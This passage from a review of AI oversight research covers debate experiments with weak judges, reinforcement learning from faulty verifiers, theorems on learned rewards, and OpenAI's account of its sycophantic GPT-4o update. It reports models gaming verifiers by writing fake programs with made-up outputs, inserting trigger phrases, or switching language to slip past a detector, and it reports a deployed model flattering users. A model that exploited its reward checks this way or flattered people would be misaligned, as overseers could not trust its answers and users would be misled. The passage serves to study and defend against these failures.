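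The judges who began with a false belief about the general topic are a closer match for systematic error. Of the 45 such people in the debate group, 20 per cent chose the true statement before the debate and 44 per cent after it. That gain was not significant after correction, and it left them below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. The judges were also told to give up the belief if they had good reasons to, so these figures may partly measure how a model handles conflicting instructions.

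Adding judges helped only under some conditions. The accuracy of majority votes by groups of three people rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent after debate. Panels of seven AI judges that discussed the debate improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when the judges were different models with different personas (p = 0.006), but not when all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer, and they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

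In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model write an answer to a problem and argue for it. A critic, played by the same model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. Their score averages the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points the score rose compared with debates without a critic.

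| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain from the critic | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | < 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | < 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 0.93 |

With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points, which was still highly significant. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more correct ones. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

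Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three pairs that benefited and failed in the other two. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts they reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, these five pairs can't show whether either would be enough alone. A developer could measure both before relying on debate, but only on problems with known answers, and debate is meant for problems whose answers nobody knows.

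## Experiments on reinforcement learning with faulty rewards

A model trained on a fixed set of labels may copy its supervisor's mistakes, but it can't change how often the supervisor makes them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that get scored, so if some wrong answers score well, training makes the model write more of them and the supervisor's mistakes become more frequent.

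### Training on a verifier's scores

Developers often train language models on maths and programming problems by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A verifier gives each answer a score of 1 or 0, for example by comparing it with an answer key or by running the model's code on some tests. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's *advantage* is

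A = (its score − the group's average score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that programs that compare answers with a key mostly produce false negatives, for instance by rejecting "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. Language models that act as judges mostly produce false positives, and some accept a single colon as an answer.

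GRPO treats a false positive the same as a correct answer. Suppose a judge overrates answers that contain a certain phrase, and one of the model's wrong answers happens to include it. That answer gets a positive advantage, so the model uses the phrase more often in the next round, gets more reward for it and uses it still more, even without any intention to deceive.

### When random errors reverse learning

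Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when the verifier's errors are random. Every wrong answer then has the same chance of acceptance, the false positive rate (FPR), and every correct answer has the same chance of rejection, the false negative rate (FNR). A correct answer scores 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one scores FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

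Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, gives the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers, J/σ.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, and write p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the quantity that training adjusts. The average adjustment to z is proportional to −p(1 − p)J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) appears because the model learns from the contrast between correct and wrong answers, and a group in which nearly all the answers are of one kind offers little contrast. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With s for the learning rate, the result is

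dp/dt = −s · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]².

Every factor on the right except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it is negative, they eventually replace the correct ones, and if it is zero, the model drifts in no consistent direction. When both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor that applies to randomly flipped labels in classification.

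If a model gets a question right half the time, and the verifier accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, then correct answers score 0.9 on average, wrong answers 0.2, and the group 0.55. Subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.5, gives correct answers an average advantage of +0.7 and wrong ones −0.7. With a perfect verifier these would be +1 and −1, so the model learns in the right direction at 70 per cent of the speed. If the verifier instead accepts 60 per cent of wrong answers and rejects half the correct ones, wrong answers score higher on average, and training makes the model worse.

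Rad and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 Python problems by randomly corrupting the programs' test results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, five times at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems.

| FPR | FNR | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
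| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

As predicted, the direction of learning changed at J = 0. The theory also predicts that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but that smaller values take longer to reach it. The experiment can't confirm this because each run ended after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. For a developer with a fixed budget, random errors therefore lower accuracy as well as slow training. Many developers also penalize a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that J then affects the final accuracy too, because training stops where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance.

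### Flipped rewards in maths and code

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every correct answer to those questions scored 0 and every wrong answer scored 1. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With no flips, its accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 75.85 per cent. With 40 per cent of questions flipped, where J is 0.2, it still reached 72.02 per cent. With 50 per cent flipped, where J is zero, training failed.

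Llama-3.1-8B, which is of similar size, fell to zero accuracy on the same test when the rewards for 30 per cent of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also held it back when the rewards were correct. A positive J therefore did not guarantee success, even with random errors.

The best evidence for programming comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of tests its programs passed on 90 others, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers. With clean rewards, the model scored 0.890 late in training. When rewards were flipped for up to 20 per cent of groups, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of that. It was 2 points lower at 30 per cent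 and fell substantially at 40 per cent. These estimates are rough, since the true effect at 20 per cent could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues also explain why flipping a whole group does so little damage. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group and leaves the sizes unchanged. If this happens to a share η of groups, the average advantage is

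(1 − η)A + η(−A) = (1 − 2η)A,

which points the same way as A for any η below one half. Flipping the scores of individual answers is different, because it changes which answers in a group look best. Lv and colleagues expected such flips to matter little. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, however, flipping a random 10 per cent of individual answers or tests lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, compared with about 1 point or less for whole groups. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

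In both studies the flips were artificial, and Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time a problem came up, so no error persisted long enough for the model to learn it. When they used a small language model as the judge instead, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The score then fell while the judge's ratings kept rising. With a larger judge, the best score was 0.871. There was only one run per judge, so the comparison isn't enough to tell which of the judges' errors mattered.

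High scores on MATH-500 may exaggerate how much reward noise a model can withstand on problems it has never seen. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, and it briefly reached 70.21 per cent on MATH-500. They conclude that the model could already reason and that training only brought this out. The model may also have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculations. It improved steadily with correct rewards, learned erratically with random or incorrect ones, and collapsed quickly when the rewards were inverted.

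### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A developer can estimate J before training by comparing the verifier's scores with known answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) did this for two reward models on school maths problems. One accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 32.4 per cent of correct ones, so its J was 0.46. The other accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. Correcting the training signal from the second reward model for its error rates raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent.

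Such estimates describe answers the developer collected in advance, but training changes the answers the model gives. Suppose a model works step by step on 95 per cent of sums and gets a fifth of those right. On the other 5 per cent, it writes a computer program and makes up the output, and gets only 2 per cent right. The verifier judges the step-by-step answers perfectly but accepts every answer that contains a program. It accepts only about 6 per cent of all wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, so J looks excellent at 0.94.

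Yet a program always gets a reward of 1, while working step by step gets 0.2 on average. Unless the model's arithmetic improves fast enough, training shifts it towards programs. By the time it writes only programs, its accuracy has fallen from 19 to 2 per cent, the verifier accepts every wrong answer, and J has dropped to zero without ever being negative. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but their equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Here acceptance depends on whether the model writes a program, so even an up-to-date J can fail to show that training will lower accuracy.

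In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started from a perfect verifier and added one type of error at a time. Before training, the models got 20.6 and 16.2 per cent of new sums right, respectively.

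| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
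| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. With "Certainly", a model put the word at the start and then did the sum as usual. It soon got full reward for every answer, so it stopped improving. With "python", it learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an arbitrary number presented as the program's output.

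To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average, which they call its *conditional advantage*. "Reason step by" was common and tended to appear in worse answers. Rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and accuracy fell to 2 per cent. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers but was about half as common, and it disappeared from the model's answers before it could do harm, leaving accuracy at 89 per cent. With common phrases that tended to appear in better answers, such as "to the result", accuracy stopped improving at around 70 per cent.

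A lower initial error rate did not always mean less damage. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the final accuracy was worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. A verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false negative rate near 100 per cent, so J was close to zero. Training still recovered, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repeated English words that caused the language detector to fail.

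The "python" trigger also had much less effect when it didn't always work. If it fired 80 per cent of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. If it fired half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi explain this by a low conditional advantage. But Egashira and colleagues calculate that quantity from the true scores, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger fires. The difference in rewards is a more plausible explanation. A model earns about 0.5 by using a trigger that fires half the time, and can earn more than 0.85 by learning to add correctly. At 80 per cent the two rewards are close, and at 100 per cent correct addition can never earn more than the trigger.

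These triggers were artificial, but real verifiers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as judge in which 94 per cent of the trained model's answers became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted. Verifiers can also miss a larger share of wrong answers as models improve. One without an answer key caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from strong ones.

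Not every systematic error leads to collapse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs throughout 800 steps of training. This inflated the reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed and false positives did not increase. In another study, the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. The average loss on maths tests grew from 1.5 points when a tenth of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was. These errors are tied to particular questions, so a model can't get more reward by changing its style. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

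### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Egashira and colleagues could observe the collapse because they also had a perfect verifier. A developer who had one would train on it instead of the faulty one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of training is not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts.

Training uses only the verifier's score, so the model writes the same answers with the same probabilities whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. The data are therefore the same in both cases, as with the raters who approve every polite fraud. An alarm based only on these data that went off 90 per cent of the time when some accepted answers were wrong would go off just as often when all of them were correct.

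Suppose a model gives two kinds of accepted answer, X and Y, and the training record doesn't show which kind is correct and which is wrong. A change to training that makes Y rarer without making X rarer helps if Y is wrong but does damage if Y is correct. So even when we know that some accepted answers are wrong, no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

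The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible standard of correctness, but someone may still be able to notice the errors. An engineer who read the "python" answers would see that the outputs were invented, by using knowledge of arithmetic that isn't in the record. In practice, then, developers need some source of information about correctness other than the verifier.

Moya and colleagues propose *audits*, which reveal whether a particular accepted answer is really correct. Simply penalizing the errors that audits find could also suppress correct answers, because the same network produces both. They therefore remove the part of the penalty that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, then

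accepted answers = correct answers + accepted errors.

A correction that does not change the total must add to the correct answers whatever it takes from the errors. The theorem applies only if the audits cover every accepted error the model produces and the correction is stronger than the verifier reward's push towards errors.

An experiment tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that got those two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent were correct. With audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2 per cent were correct, which is encouraging because the theorem assumes full coverage.

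The audits were always right, so the method still relies on perfect oversight labels, though it needs fewer of them. The task was also tiny, and a quarter of accepted answers could be far too many for people to check in a large training run.

How often the perfect verifier is needed depends on the type of error. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and the perfect one. When the errors had only stopped progress, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough. With the "python" trigger, they needed it on every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

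Auditing the verifier can take less work. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, checking 16 sample answers per programming task predicted which tests would let wrong programs through, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. In another study, training judges to resist the phrases that had fooled them prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found phrases that fooled the improved judges between 9 and 31 per cent of the time, so a model that trained for longer might find them too.

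### Theorems on learned rewards

In RLHF, the verifier is a reward model that gives each answer a numerical score. Developers usually check it by measuring its average error on a set of answers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy trained on a reward model with low average error can still have high regret, which is the shortfall in true reward from the best possible policy.

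Suppose the marketplace trains an assistant to answer complaints. The best reply has a true value of 0.9. A reply that promises a refund the customer will never get has a true value of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. If this reply makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and every other score is exact, the average error is only 0.001. An assistant that maximizes the learned reward will still send the false promise every time, so its regret is 0.9.

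Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough average error guarantees low regret, provided the data include every possible action. How small depends on how rare the rarest action is. In the example, an average error below 0.0009 would have been enough, because the false promise would then have scored less than 0.9. But a language model can write far more replies than any dataset contains, and some harmful ones may be millions of times rarer than one in a thousand. For any fixed average error above zero, some realistic sources of data allow high regret.

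Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible when developers penalize the model for its KL divergence from its original behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that an answer's score is its true value plus an independent error. They show that the penalty is nearly useless if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

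Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t². An error above a million then occurs in one answer in a trillion. Now let a new policy give such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behave exactly like the original. Its average score rises by at least about 1,000. The KL divergence is roughly

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10^(−12)) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02,

so the penalty barely registers the change. The answers are no better than before, because the extreme scores come entirely from error. By going further into the tail, a policy can make its score as high as it likes at almost no cost in divergence.

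If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1,000 requires a divergence of at least 500,000. A model can then earn reward with less divergence by giving better answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the best policies can reach arbitrarily high true value as developers relax the penalty. They also examined the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their result for heavy-tailed errors is a concern for possible future rewards rather than current ones. That result also doesn't apply to a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, since such scores have no extreme values. However, a model can still exploit a common trigger without moving far from where it started. If 5 per cent of its original answers contain the trigger, using only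 those answers requires a divergence of only ln 20, or about 3.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

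OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

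The standard tests did not catch the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and in trials, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Those trials had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up signal, because both measured what users liked. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it launched the model because the other results were good.

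The case shows a plausible systematic error in a deployed system, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. It described its explanation as an early assessment. Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.
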